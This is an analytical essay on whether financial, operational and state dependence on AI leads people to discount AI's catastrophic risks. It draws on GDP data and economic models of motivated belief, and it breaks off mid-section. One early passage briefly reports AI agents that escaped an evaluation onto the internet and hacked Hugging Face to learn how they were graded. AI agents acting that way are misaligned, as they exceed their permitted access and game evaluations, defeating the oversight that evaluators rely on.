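# Economic Dependence on AI and the Motivated Discounting of Its Catastrophic Risks

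## What it means to depend on AI and to discount its dangers

A person, firm or government is economically dependent on artificial intelligence (AI) if giving up or slowing the technology would deprive them of a large share of their income, wealth, revenue or working capacity. Motivated discounting means judging a risk smaller than one's evidence supports, because a large risk would be costly or painful to accept. Whether dependence leads to discounting now matters in practice because companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, and some of the people who build it warn that it could end in catastrophe.

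The discounting view is that deeper dependence on AI will lead people to play down its catastrophic risks, as tobacco, lead and oil companies played down the harm their products did. The competing scrutiny view is that larger stakes will bring closer examination of those risks, because more investors, insurers, rivals and regulators will have a reason to look.

Suppose two groups have the same evidence about AI, but only one would lose a lot if AI slowed down. The discounting view predicts that the group with more to lose will give the lower estimate of danger. The scrutiny view predicts that this group's estimate will be better informed, whether higher or lower. Each view could be right about different people. A company might discount a danger that its insurer examines carefully, and the response to that danger would then depend largely on which of them decides.

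Catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or extinction. It does not include job losses, fraud or a stock market crash. AI has never caused a catastrophe of this kind, so nobody can estimate the chance from past frequencies. People rely instead on smaller incidents and arguments about where those lead. In 2026, for example, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the evaluators were grading them. Many AI safety researchers saw this as a crisis of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) took what they called a middle ground between those researchers and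 cybersecurity specialists.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyze the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show. They extracted 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 of them optimistic and 106 pessimistic, and found that the two sides disagreed over forecasts and causes but rarely over current facts. For example, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regarded human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun argued that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough and that AI will develop gradually. Yampolskiy argued that nobody can guarantee permanent control of AI and that an existential failure allows no second try.

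### Four things that look alike from outside

LeCun drew a salary from a company spending heavily on AI, and Yampolskiy writes books about AI risk, so suspicious listeners may question both men's motives. Koçak and colleagues drew no conclusion from such facts and made no claim about why speakers argue as they do. They warned that the reasoning people express may not match the reasoning that produced their opinion. They also found that, within a topic, optimists and pessimists relied on much the same mix of facts, forecasts, causal claims and values. Reading an argument closely is therefore a poor way to find the motive behind it.

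At least four states of mind could explain a company's decision to keep building increasingly capable AI. They differ in the chance of catastrophe that the decision-maker's evidence supports, the chance the decision-maker believes, and the chance the decision-maker states in public. The percentages here are invented.

| State of mind | Evidence supports | Decision-maker believes | Decision-maker states |
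|---|---|---|---|
| Honest low estimate | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Knowing gamble | 5% | 5% | 5%, or nothing |
| Lie | 5% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Motivated discounting | 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The gambler estimates the chance of catastrophe correctly and thinks the risk is worth taking. If *p* is that chance, *L* the loss a catastrophe would bring and *B* the benefit of going ahead, the gambler goes ahead when *B* is larger than *p* × *L*. Some gamblers count only the part of *L* that would fall on themselves. Others believe a rival will build the system anyway, so stopping would hardly lower *p*. Gamblers are recognizable because a change in the payoffs changes their decision but not their estimate of *p*. For example, a gambler who puts the chance at 5% may well stop if the rival drops out, while still putting it at 5%.

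Someone who lies about AI's dangers privately acts on a higher estimate of the risk than the one they state in public, and internal memos, unusual insurance purchases or quiet sales of shares would show it. The same records would not expose a motivated discounter, who believes the public statement and so will not have bought the insurance. An executive who keeps the family fortune in company shares gives decent evidence of sincerity, but a sincere person can still have judged the risk with a bias toward the answer that suits them.

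The remaining two cases, the honest low estimate and the motivated one, are hard to tell apart because both are sincere. "Honest" describes how a person reached the estimate, and an honest estimate can be badly wrong. Two tests could distinguish them. The first is to change the person's stake while the evidence stays the same. If an engineer's estimate of danger drops in the months after she receives stock options, and nothing new has come out about the technology, the options are a likely cause. The second is to give the same person good and bad news of equal quality and see whether she checks both with equal care. Motivated reasoning means applying a laxer standard to evidence when it favours a conclusion one wants to reach.

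Comparing people at a single moment cannot show whether economic dependence on AI makes them discount its dangers. If employees of AI companies think AI is safer than outsiders do, the job may have biased their judgement, or they may have taken the job because they already thought AI was safe, while more worried candidates stayed away. A test must also check for the opposite bias, since people whose grants or reputation depend on raising alarm have a reason to overestimate the danger.

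One well-known low estimate of AI's dangers does fairly well on the equal-care test. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, classes AI with electricity and the internet. It argues that AI may transform society, but that it is a mistake to treat AI as something like a separate species. The essay describes a median outcome, gives no probabilities and makes predictions that others can check against events. A few months later, many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing, which seemed to support the thesis. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) did not accept this as support, and wrote that readers whom GPT-5 had moved toward their view possibly did not understand the argument. When the loss-of-control incidents of 2026 seemed to count against them, they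 responded with an essay of more than 13,000 words.

None of this makes them right. Predicting a median outcome does not rule out extreme ones, so a person can expect AI to turn out like electricity and still give catastrophe a one in twenty chance. They also have a stake in having been right, because they renamed their newsletter after the essay and have begun to expand the essay into a book. But pessimists with books have the same kind of stake, and it is different from depending on AI.

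### Three kinds of dependence

Dependence on AI is measured by how much someone would lose by stopping. Frequency of use is a poor measure of this, because a person who asks a chatbot for recipes every evening could stop and lose little. Financial dependence comes from investment in AI and the share prices tied to it. Operational dependence grows as firms and workers lose the ability to do their daily jobs without AI. State dependence comes from the tax revenue and national power that AI provides. These three kinds of dependence affect different people and can change independently.

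The best figures are for financial dependence. In *The macro implications of the AI investment boom*, Slok, van Steenis and colleagues (2026) reported that analysts expected combined capital expenditure by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to reach $892 billion in 2026 and $1,131 billion in 2027, up from the $465 billion and $495 billion expected a year earlier. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers, chips and power supply. Spending by the largest cloud companies averages 1.9% of American GDP over 2022 to 2029, compared with 2.3% for the railroads between 1865 and 1890 and 1.1% for the telecom boom around 2000. The Harvard economist Jason Furman measured the American buildout more directly in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), putting data centers and the equipment inside them at about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year.

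How much of American growth does all this explain? Published answers run from roughly nothing to 92%.

### Why the growth figures disagree

Most of the disagreement is about imports. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians add up consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtract imports. If an American company buys $100 million of servers from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100 million, and GDP doesn't change. If it pays American builders $100 million to construct the building that houses the servers, nearly all of that adds to GDP. Furman assumed that imports made up about 90% of spending on computers, 80% on communications equipment and only 10% on construction, or 75% overall. By the third quarter of 2026, data center spending had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, and about one percentage point of that had gone to imported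 equipment. Using FRB/US, the Federal Reserve staff's economic model, he found that the buildout by itself had made GDP about 0.3% larger than it would otherwise have been.

The latest official figures support two different accounts of how much AI contributes to U.S. growth. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put annual growth at 4.3%, up from a first estimate of 3.4%. In *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, Brown (2026) attributed the upgrade to consumer spending and to business investment driven by AI. Two days later, in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn used the same release to show that the bureau had raised its figures for both AI-related investment and AI-related imports, and that the amount the investment added to growth was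 about equal to the amount the imports subtracted. On that accounting, which leaves out the construction of data centers, AI's direct contribution to growth in the quarter was close to zero.

Analysts also disagree about what to count. Knightley (2026), in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, an analysis for the bank ING, tried several definitions on growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026:

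- All "information processing" equipment, software and data centers came to 50% of growth. But this category takes in medical instruments and photocopiers.
- Computers, their peripherals and software alone came to 44%.
- With net imports of computers and chips taken off, the share fell to 36%.

Even the last figure includes ordinary office computers, and Knightley settled on about a third. His estimate is still well above Chinn's, though both subtracted imports. Part of the gap probably arises because one estimate covers a full year and the other a single quarter, and part because of prices. Chip prices have risen sharply, and Knightley adjusted for this with a producer price index, which makes the real growth in imports look smaller.

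The choice of period also matters because a sector's share of growth rises when the rest of the economy does badly. Furman's 92%, which Knightley cites, covered the first half of 2025, when little outside technology was growing, and did not account for imports. Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth* attributes 1.3 of roughly 2 percentage points of growth over three quarters to AI investment. Analysts at Pantheon Macroeconomics put the share much lower for the year to the end of 2025, at nearly a fifth of 2.2% growth, as Edwards (2026) reported in *AI capex and the 'wealth effect' from tech stocks*.

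A share of growth does not show what would happen if AI spending stopped, because some of the builders, chips and credit would go elsewhere. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, pointed to businesses that cannot find construction workers because data centers have hired them. Furman noted that private investment outside data centers and their equipment has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. One economist could therefore publish both the 92% figure and the 0.3% one without contradicting himself. The larger number divides up the growth that happened, while the smaller one compares it with a simulated economy that had no boom. The smaller number is the relevant one here because dependence is about what we would lose by giving something up.

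It may not be the one that influences people, though. The discounting view concerns what people feel they stand to lose, and a finance minister who has read that AI supplies 65% of growth will feel much more dependent than the simulation warrants.

### The wealth effect

Share prices may matter more than construction. When stocks rise, their owners feel richer and spend more, which economists call the wealth effect. Including the stock market boom doubles Furman's estimate of the addition to GDP, to about 0.6%. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT launched in November 2022. *AI wealth effect* (Peck and Phillips, 2026) reported that household stock holdings reached $74 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, after the largest quarterly dollar gain in household wealth on record. These holdings can also lose value, and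 by 17 November the S&P 500 index had fallen about 5% from its recent high (Marketplace, *A falling stock market could put a dent in consumer spending*, 2026).

*Mysteries of the AI Bubble* (Baker, 2026) uses the conventional estimate that people spend about 3 cents of each extra dollar of stock wealth. A 30% fall in the market would then destroy $24 trillion of wealth and cut yearly consumption by $720 billion, a bit more than 2% of GDP. Baker thinks this, together with a collapse in AI investment, would almost certainly cause a recession. Furman believes the effect has shrunk to 1 cent since the pandemic, in which case the same crash would cut yearly consumption by about $240 billion. Knightley assumes 1.5 cents, because rich households own most of the shares and spend little of what they gain. But *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (Mitra and Rapach, 2026), a paper from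 the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, found that the response of consumption to stock wealth has strengthened over time. These findings may be compatible, because spending can change more even when people spend fewer cents of each dollar, if stock wealth has grown enough.

Chinn returned to the question in Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026). He cited an estimate by Bigot and Espic, published by the Banque de France, that rising share wealth produced about half of the 2% growth in American consumption in 2025. He reckoned that losing that support would not by itself make GDP shrink, but that a disorderly fall in share prices would also spread uncertainty, so he left the outcome open.

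By these numbers, the United States as a whole depends less on the AI boom than headlines suggest. In Furman's model, the end of the boom lowers growth by half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter point the year after, which is far from a recession, though he offers it as one model among several. A small group would lose far more. According to Peck and Phillips, the richest 1% of Americans hold 51% of stocks and mutual fund shares, and the poorer half hold less than 1%. If the discounting view is right, large shareholders and the companies they own should discount AI's dangers the most, and the half of the population that owns almost no stock should hardly discount them at all.

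A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn years from now. *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy*, from the Economic Policy Institute, makes the same point about data centers, which companies build because they expect profits and will stop building if that expectation changes. Econbrowser lists a change in the perceived policy environment among the things that could lower prices. So shareholders can lose money as soon as other people take catastrophic risk seriously enough to restrict AI, even if no catastrophe ever comes. That gives them a reason to want both the public and themselves to be calm about the risk, which could lead them to lie to others about it or discount it themselves.

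### Dependence in daily work and in government

Operational dependence is harder to measure. Households spend very little on AI directly. Bank data that Knightley cites suggest that only 2–3% of American households, perhaps three or four million, pay for AI tools, typically $20 to $30 a month. Many more people use free versions, but neither number measures how hard it would be to stop. The research described above includes small examples of relying on AI for work. Furman worked with the Federal Reserve's model through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and Koçak and colleagues used language models to read a debate about the dangers of AI. In both cases people could have done the work more slowly by other means.

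An employer's position changes once it stops keeping other means of doing the work. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve's Beige Book, a survey of business conditions, found that AI had not yet much affected staffing in most districts, though firms in some districts had delayed or reduced hiring because of it. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 112,713 announced job cuts that employers attributed to AI, 24% of the total. But a company that wants to look modern has a motive to exaggerate its dependence on AI, and Challenger itself pointed out that naming AI in a layoff announcement can win over investors.

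No precise figure exists for the state's dependence on AI, but Furman's simulation allows a rough estimate. If the boom has raised GDP by 0.6%, that is about $200 billion a year. The federal government collects about 17 cents of each dollar of GDP, so the boom brings in perhaps $35 billion a year in extra revenue, about half a percent of federal spending. Taxes on capital gains would add to this, possibly by a lot. The revenue is significant, but the government could replace it.

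Governments can also depend on AI for national power. Knightley notes that the American government sees AI as a critical economic and security issue and has been willing to support the industry. A government that slows down loses more ground if its rivals keep going than if they slow down too, which makes state dependence unusually sensitive to beliefs about what rivals will do. The forecast that "the other side will never stop" may be accurate, but it is also what an official who does not want to stop would like to believe, so it needs the same two tests as an estimate of the danger.

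### Collingridge's dilemma

Even people with no bias can end up stuck with a dangerous technology. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained how in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can change it easily, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, factories, jobs, habits and laws have been built around the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

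On the discounting view, the dilemma is worse. Collingridge assumed that knowledge does arrive, if late. But by then people have the most to lose from believing the evidence, and if they discount it, they don't gain the knowledge even by waiting. Theories of why anyone would choose to believe a risk is small try to explain when this happens. On the scrutiny view, by contrast, people with money in a technology pay to find out what is wrong with it, so the knowledge comes sooner, perhaps while change is still practical.

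Both accounts are harder to apply to catastrophic risk. Evidence about an ordinary hazard builds up as people fall ill or machines break, but conclusive evidence of an extinction risk might come only with the catastrophe itself. Everyone therefore has to judge the risk from near misses and smaller failures, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Well-informed people interpret these events differently, and motivated reasoning is easiest when the evidence is ambiguous.

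Collingridge advised keeping decisions reversible, so that mistakes stay easy to correct. By that standard, AI in late 2026 is a mixed case. Railroads last for generations, but AI chips go out of date within several years, so the companies buying them must repeatedly decide whether to continue. Most of the equipment comes from abroad, which limits how much production the United States would lose if the orders stopped. But the forecast for 2027 spending more than doubled in twelve months, and share prices already reflect an expectation that the spending will pay off. Skills may prove the hardest thing to recover, because a firm that stops hiring beginners in 2026 will have nobody with four years' experience in 2030.

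## Why people would choose to believe a risk is small

Unlike Collingridge's dilemma, the discounting view assumes that people have a reason to misjudge a danger, and standard economics doesn't supply one. In a textbook model, more information never hurts, because a person can ignore whatever doesn't help them choose better, so nobody would want a false belief. To explain motivated discounting, economists have to assume that people get pleasure or pain from their beliefs about an event before it happens.

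### Workers who turn down safety equipment

*The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982), by George Akerlof and William Dickens, assumes that people can choose what they believe. Cognitive dissonance is the psychologist Leon Festinger's term for the discomfort people feel when their actions clash with their beliefs. As FEE, an American free-market foundation, summarizes the argument, workers take a dangerous job because it pays more, then find the thought of the danger uncomfortable and convince themselves that the job is safe. When safety equipment becomes available, they don't buy it. Akerlof and Dickens used this to argue for safety laws, since workers who no longer believe in a danger won't protect themselves from it.

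These workers know about the danger when they accept the higher wage, but they lose sight of it afterwards through what Yang (2025) describes as gradual desensitization. The same could happen to an AI engineer. She might join a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) knowing that some colleagues fear a catastrophe, decide after a year that the fear is overblown, and then see no point in a proposed outside audit.

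Real workers seem to judge risk more accurately than this. In an article for Econlib, an online economics library, Kip Viscusi reports that 24% of workers in the safest industries regard their jobs as dangerous, compared with 100% in the most hazardous. American workers also earn about $245 billion a year (in 2004 dollars) in extra pay for risking injury, which employers would have little reason to offer if nobody noticed the risk. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (1984), by Viscusi and Charles O'Connor, also cites evidence that workers' perceptions of risk rise with the actual risk in their industry.

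These findings rule out a workforce that thinks dangerous jobs are safe, but workers could still underestimate the danger and judge a 5% risk to be 3%, for example. Perceived risk can rise with actual risk and still fall short of it. The extra pay is also compatible with Akerlof and Dickens's model, in which workers ask for it before their beliefs shift.

Workers may also underestimate a danger without any motive to do so. *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Research on Workplace Injuries?* (Seabury, Reville and colleagues, 2005) attributes this to familiarity. People judge how likely an accident is by how easily they can remember one, and a task they do every day without harm stops seeming remarkable. Railway shunters, who couple and uncouple train cars, overestimated the risk of tasks with a dangerous reputation and underestimated the risk of routine ones. An engineer who uses an AI model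 daily and sees nothing go wrong could come to worry less in the same way, even if she earned nothing from it.

However, higher pay could produce less motivated discounting, by the logic of Dickens's later paper *Crime and Punishment Again*. The paper considers people who decide not to commit crimes. When the punishment is mild, they need a further reason to stay honest, so they come to believe that crime pays badly. A severe punishment is reason enough, so people who face one never form that belief and may commit more crimes when a good opportunity comes up. Similarly, an engineer on a modest salary has to believe her work is safe, while one who earns millions can tell herself she does it for the money.

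### Living with a forecast

Later models rely less on past choices and more on anticipatory utility, the pleasure or dread a person feels now about what they expect to happen later. *Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) describes the trade-off this creates for someone who gets bad news. Accepting the news leads to better decisions but means living with grim prospects, perhaps for years, while playing it down lets them feel better until they have to face the outcome. Some people avoid the news altogether, such as the many at risk of Huntington's disease who refuse a free, accurate and anonymous test.

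People distort their beliefs most easily when their own errors do them little harm. Economists usually illustrate this with voting. One vote almost never decides an election, so a voter can hold a mistaken view of economic policy with almost no personal consequences. Bénabou and Tirole think this example is too simple, because people also gain or lose friends through their politics. But the reasoning about voting also applies to any collective danger that one person can barely influence.

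### A worked example with invented numbers

The engineer's evidence supports a 5% chance of catastrophe, and she would consider a catastrophe as bad as losing $10 million. She can accept the 5% or persuade herself that the chance is 0.1%. Suppose the weight she puts on anticipatory utility, *s*, is 0.01, so that expecting a loss hurts a hundredth as much as suffering it.

- With the accurate belief she expects to lose 5% of $10 million, or $500,000. The dread costs her a hundredth of that, $5,000.
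- With the false belief she expects to lose $10,000, and the dread costs her $100.

The low estimate is therefore worth $4,900 to her in comfort.

She has to weigh this against what she would have done if she had held the accurate belief. Objecting to the next release would cost her $1,000 in bonus and goodwill. She is one of several thousand employees, and her objection would lower the chance of catastrophe by one in a million, which is worth $10 to her. She would therefore keep quiet even if she believed the 5% figure, so she loses nothing by holding the false belief. If objecting were free, the false belief would cost her $10, because it would keep her from making an objection worth that much to her.

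Now suppose she runs the release, and her objection would cut the chance from 5% to 4.9%. That cut is worth $10,000 to her, or $9,000 after the cost of objecting. If she held the false belief, she would not object, because she would think nearly all the danger was imaginary. She would give up $9,000 for about $4,800 of comfort (objecting would itself have relieved $100 of dread), so she is better off with the accurate belief. This holds as long as her objection lowers the chance by more than about 0.06 percentage points.

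A worse catastrophe affects these two people in opposite ways. If the loss doubles to $20 million, the junior engineer's comfort doubles to $9,800, while her objection is still worth only $20, so she has a stronger reason to believe the risk is small. The head of the release gains $19,000 by facing the facts and gives up only about $9,600 of comfort. The discounting view could therefore be right about the many people who have little influence over AI, and the scrutiny view could be right about the few who have a lot.

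Economic dependence can undo the second result. In the example of the $10 million loss, suppose objecting would cost the head of the release $50,000 in unvested shares, which she gets only if she stays. She would then keep quiet even with an accurate belief, because her objection is worth only $10,000 to her. Since an accurate belief would no longer change what she does, she can again have the $4,900 of comfort without losing anything.

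The example also exposes a weakness in the theory. A retired teacher with the same evidence and no influence over AI would get the same comfort from believing the risk is 0.1%, so dread alone would make nearly everyone discount the danger, whether or not they depend on AI. Many people don't, perhaps because they put less weight on dread or find it hard to ignore what they have read. The engineer would also stay realistic if avoiding the evidence took effort worth more than $4,900.

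### What kind of stake bends belief

Bénabou and Tirole describe another way dependence affects belief, which they call stakes-dependent beliefs. The more a person owns of something that is hard to sell and worth more if the news is good, the stronger their incentive to deny bad news. This could be a house, unvested shares or ten years of specialized skill. Denying the news makes them want to put in more, which gives them more to protect.

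*Priors and Desires* sets out a theory of wishful thinking in which only the differences between payoffs matter, so adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change a person's beliefs. An engineer's fixed salary should therefore have little effect on how dangerous she thinks AI is if she would earn the same elsewhere, while stock options that pay only if AI keeps growing should have a large effect. In Kovach (2015), people give too much weight to outcomes in which their own past actions pay off. The two theories make different predictions about someone who inherits shares in an AI chipmaker. Her estimate of AI's danger should fall at once under the first theory, but it need not under Kovach's, because she didn't choose the shares.

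Bénabou and Tirole list three signs that a belief is motivated: the person errs in the direction they would like, direct challenges make them angry where a merely confused person would welcome more data, and ability and education don't protect against the error. In research by Dan Kahan and colleagues that Bénabou and Tirole cite, people who scored highest on tests of numeracy and reflection reasoned better about neutral questions but were more likely to explain away unwelcome evidence on politically charged ones, such as climate change. Technical skill may therefore help an AI researcher find good arguments for a conclusion that suits her.

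### How denial spreads through a group

So far each person has decided alone. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, asks when one person's denial makes denial more attractive to others. Members of a group work on a joint project, and each either makes an effort (1) or doesn't (0). Each member's final payoff is

*θ* × [*α* × own effort + (1 − *α*) × average effort of the others]

Here *θ* is the eventual value of effort on the project, and *α* is the share of the payoff that depends on the member's own effort. The remaining share, 1 − *α*, depends on other people. Before anyone acts, the whole group sees the same news, which is good with probability *q* and bad otherwise. If the news is good, *θ* takes its high value, *θ*H, and if it is bad, *θ* takes its low value, *θ*L.

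While waiting for the outcome, a member's wellbeing is

−*c* × own effort + *s* × expected payoff + *δ* × expected payoff

The cost of effort is *c*. As before, *s* is the weight on anticipatory utility and *δ* is the weight on the payoff itself. *δ* is at most 1 because the payoff comes later. When *s* is zero, the person is the textbook economic agent, who never gains from a false belief.

A member who gets bad news can accept it and stop working, or treat it as good news and carry on. Bénabou assumes that people know their own habits. Someone who always discards bad news can't take its absence as proof that all is well, so denying it returns them to the original probability *q*, which leaves them hopeful but not certain.

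Whether denial spreads among colleagues depends on whether *θ*L is above or below zero. If it is above zero, the project does some good even in bad times, as when a losing sports team keeps trying. Colleagues who ignore bad news help everyone by continuing to work, which makes the news easier to bear and so limits denial. If *θ*L is below zero, continuing does damage. Each colleague who ignores the news makes the true situation worse, which makes the others less willing to face it, so denial spreads. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

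The condition for contagion strong enough to trap a whole group is

(1 − *q*) × (*θ*H − *θ*L) < (1 − *α*) × (−*θ*L)

The left-hand side is the basic temptation to believe in the good outcome, which exists whatever the others do. The right-hand side is the harm that other people's delusions do to one member. When the harm is larger than the temptation, there is a range of values of *s* in which two identical groups can end up in opposite states. Everyone in one group faces the facts while everyone in the other denies them, and no member of either group gains by switching alone.

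A hypothetical example shows how much depends on having a way out. Suppose good news has a 90% chance, and the project is worth 10 after good news and −20 after bad news. Suppose also that effort has a disutility of 0.5, *s* and *δ* both equal 1, and denial takes no effort.

| Share of a member's payoff in others' hands | Response to bad news |
|---|---|
| 0% | Accepts it, whatever colleagues do |
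| 50% | Does what colleagues do |
| 90% | Denies it, even if colleagues accept it |

As the share rises, a member's own mistakes harm them less and other people's mistakes harm them more, and both changes favor denial. But the result is sensitive to *s*. If *s* is 0.01, as in the engineer's example, nobody in any of these groups would deny the news. Nobody has measured *s* for AI workers, so the model can show how denial might spread among them, but not that it does.

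People who can sell their stake and leave a group depend less on their colleagues' judgement, so Bénabou expects the most denial where skills, pensions or reputations tie people to the group. But a false belief can apparently keep people invested even when they are free to leave. Employees of the energy company Enron held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in its stock. They could have moved that money out at nearly any point before the company collapsed, and most never did. Leaving also gives no protection from some dangers, such as global warming, which is Bénabou's example, or catastrophic risk from AI. An engineer who quits loses her salary and remains as exposed to a catastrophe as before.

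### Leaders, bad news and regulators

In Bénabou's model, workers tend to copy their managers' attitude to bad news because they can lose their jobs if managers ignore it. Managers lose little if a few workers ignore bad news, so the workers' attitude has little effect on them. If this holds at AI companies, a chief executive's view of the danger will matter far more than the average engineer's, and asking engineers as well as the chief executive will add less independent information than it appears to.

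Worse news can make a group either more realistic or more prone to denial. It makes a mistaken decision more harmful, which may shock people out of denial. But it also increases the damage that deluded colleagues will do, which makes the truth harder to face. Bénabou finds that when members' fates are closely tied, the second effect can outweigh the first and lead a previously realistic group into denial. An alarming AI incident could thus make some companies more careful and others more dismissive.

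Bénabou also applies the model to investment booms. Investors who own a lot and can't sell yet have a reason to ignore signs of a crash. Regulators and politicians normally have a reason to cool the market, but once a crash would do great and unavoidable harm to the economy and their own careers, they too would rather believe that things will end well.

Parts of this fit AI poorly. Bénabou assumes that investors can't sell early or bet that prices will fall, but real investors can trade shares in Alphabet or Microsoft all day. The assumption is more realistic for data centers, unvested shares and specialized skills.

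The best evidence he offers comes from the 2008 financial crisis. Mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the market than real estate lawyers, or analysts who covered companies outside housing. They risked their own money, so their confidence in housing was probably sincere. Analysts at the banks that issued mortgage securities understood fairly well how much these would lose if house prices fell, but wrongly thought a fall very unlikely. Motivated discounting could explain this pattern, but it could also arise if people who were already confident about housing chose to work in mortgages.

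### Explanations in which nobody is deceived

Katja Grace argues in *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022) that people would build and use dangerous AI even if they judged the danger correctly. In her example, someone who needs a lawyer can pay a human $10,000 or an AI system $100. The client believes that relying on such systems is gradually disempowering humanity, and cares about that, but one purchase adds very little to the problem and saves $9,900.

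Grace's other example is a person deciding whether to deploy the largest model yet, who thinks there is a 1% chance that it is the one that threatens humanity. Cancelling the project would badly hurt their career, so they would cancel only if they valued humanity's future more than a hundred times as much as what they would lose. They would have even less reason to cancel if they expected a rival to deploy a similar model anyway.

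These people are the knowing gamblers in the earlier table. They carry on, as does the junior engineer who has persuaded herself that the risk is 0.1%, and differ from her only in their estimates of the danger. A study that records what people do without asking what they believe therefore can't distinguish Grace's account from motivated discounting.

Her argument is weaker if the catastrophe is close, because she assumes that in many scenarios the harm takes decades to arrive and falls mostly on others. An executive who could die in it within a few years has a real personal stake in avoiding it. At the engineer's valuation, a 1% chance of death is equivalent to losing $100,000, though that may still be less than the executive would lose by cancelling.

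Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, explain inaction by impatience. Let *M* be the yearly chance of human extinction and *m* a person's yearly chance of dying from anything else. A selfish person values a benefit one year away at (1 − *M*) × (1 − *m*) times the same benefit today, because she may not live to enjoy it. Someone who cares as much about her descendants as about herself, in a population of constant size, multiplies by 1 − *M* alone, because births make up for ordinary deaths but not for extinction. The risk of extinction therefore makes people impatient however much they care about their children.

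An altruist of this kind who puts *M* at 0.1% values a benefit 20 years away at 98% of its full worth. If she puts *M* at 5%, she values it at 36%. A safety project that costs $1 now and brings $2 of benefits in 20 years is worth $1.96 to her in the first case but only 72 cents in the second, so believing the risk is higher makes her turn the project down.

Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, a remedy that people believe will lower *M* itself. But in their model, even such a remedy is worth less to people who think the danger is great. If living standards stay steady, the expected future is worth 1/*M* years of life as it is now, which is 20 years if *M* is 5% and 1,000 years if it is 0.1%. Lowering *M* by 0.1 percentage points therefore adds about five months if *M* starts at 5%, but 500 years if it starts at 0.2%.

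This odd result comes from assuming the same risk every year forever. If AI instead poses a one-time danger that humanity either survives or doesn't, cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth the same whatever the starting risk. How strong the paradox is therefore depends on whether people expect the danger to pass.

The model also describes people who have already accepted the danger. Growiec and Prettner think governments currently act as if *M* were about zero, but their model doesn't explain how governments came to believe this. They suggest that people tend to deny risks that have never materialized, and people can do this without a financial stake.

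### What each theory predicts as dependence grows

| Theory | Prediction as dependence on AI grows | What it cannot predict |
|---|---|---|
| Akerlof and Dickens | People who chose AI work rate it safer after joining and want fewer safeguards | Whether very high pay strengthens the effect or removes it |
| Bénabou and Tirole | Estimates of danger fall most among people with large stakes they can't sell and little influence | How far they fall, without a measure of *s* |
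| Bénabou | Denial spreads in close groups, starting with their leaders | Which of two similar companies will face the facts |
| Familiarity, from Seabury and colleagues | Daily users grow calmer, whatever they earn from AI | Any change among shareholders who never use it |
| AI Impacts | More people build and use AI they consider dangerous, with unchanged estimates | What those estimates will be |
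| Growiec and Prettner | No direct effect; people who accept a higher risk invest less in the distant future | Why people hold the estimates they do |

The theories also suggest different remedies. Grace's client already believes in the danger, so better evidence would not help. The client would need a higher price for the AI lawyer, or a rule that applied to everyone. The workers in Akerlof and Dickens need somebody to require the safety equipment. Evidence can help Bénabou's groups, but only if people can't easily suppress it. He recommends protecting whistleblowers and a free press before bad news arrives, because a group that has already committed itself may refuse to listen, or pay to silence the person who brings the news.

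## Experiments on financial stakes and beliefs about danger

The models of denial assume that wanting something to be true makes people more likely to believe it. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether this happens, because much of the evidence can also be explained without reference to what people want.

Kunda (1990) argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that people can't simply believe what they like. Someone who wants to reach a conclusion tries to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral listener, and has to drop it if she can't find enough evidence. Her bias affects how she searches for that evidence. For example, a student who wants to believe he will do well may recall more of his past successes than his failures, and he won't realize that he would have remembered different things if he had wanted a different conclusion.

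On this account, the evidence limits how far a financial stake can influence a belief. An AI executive could hardly persuade herself that chatbots never make mistakes, since she sees them do so every week. But she could persuade herself that humans will never lose control of AI, because thoughtful people have published arguments for that view, and she may look for those arguments before looking for rebuttals.

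Kunda also reviewed experiments on people who had no preferred answer and only wanted to be right. Those who expected to have to justify their judgements to others usually thought harder and made fewer common errors. But in work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, this requirement helped only if people knew about it before they saw the evidence. Telling them afterwards, just before they answered, had no effect. An outside audit of a company's risk estimate may therefore do more good if the company expects it from the start.

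### The same behavior without a motive

In the 1970s, critics argued that people's existing beliefs could explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning.

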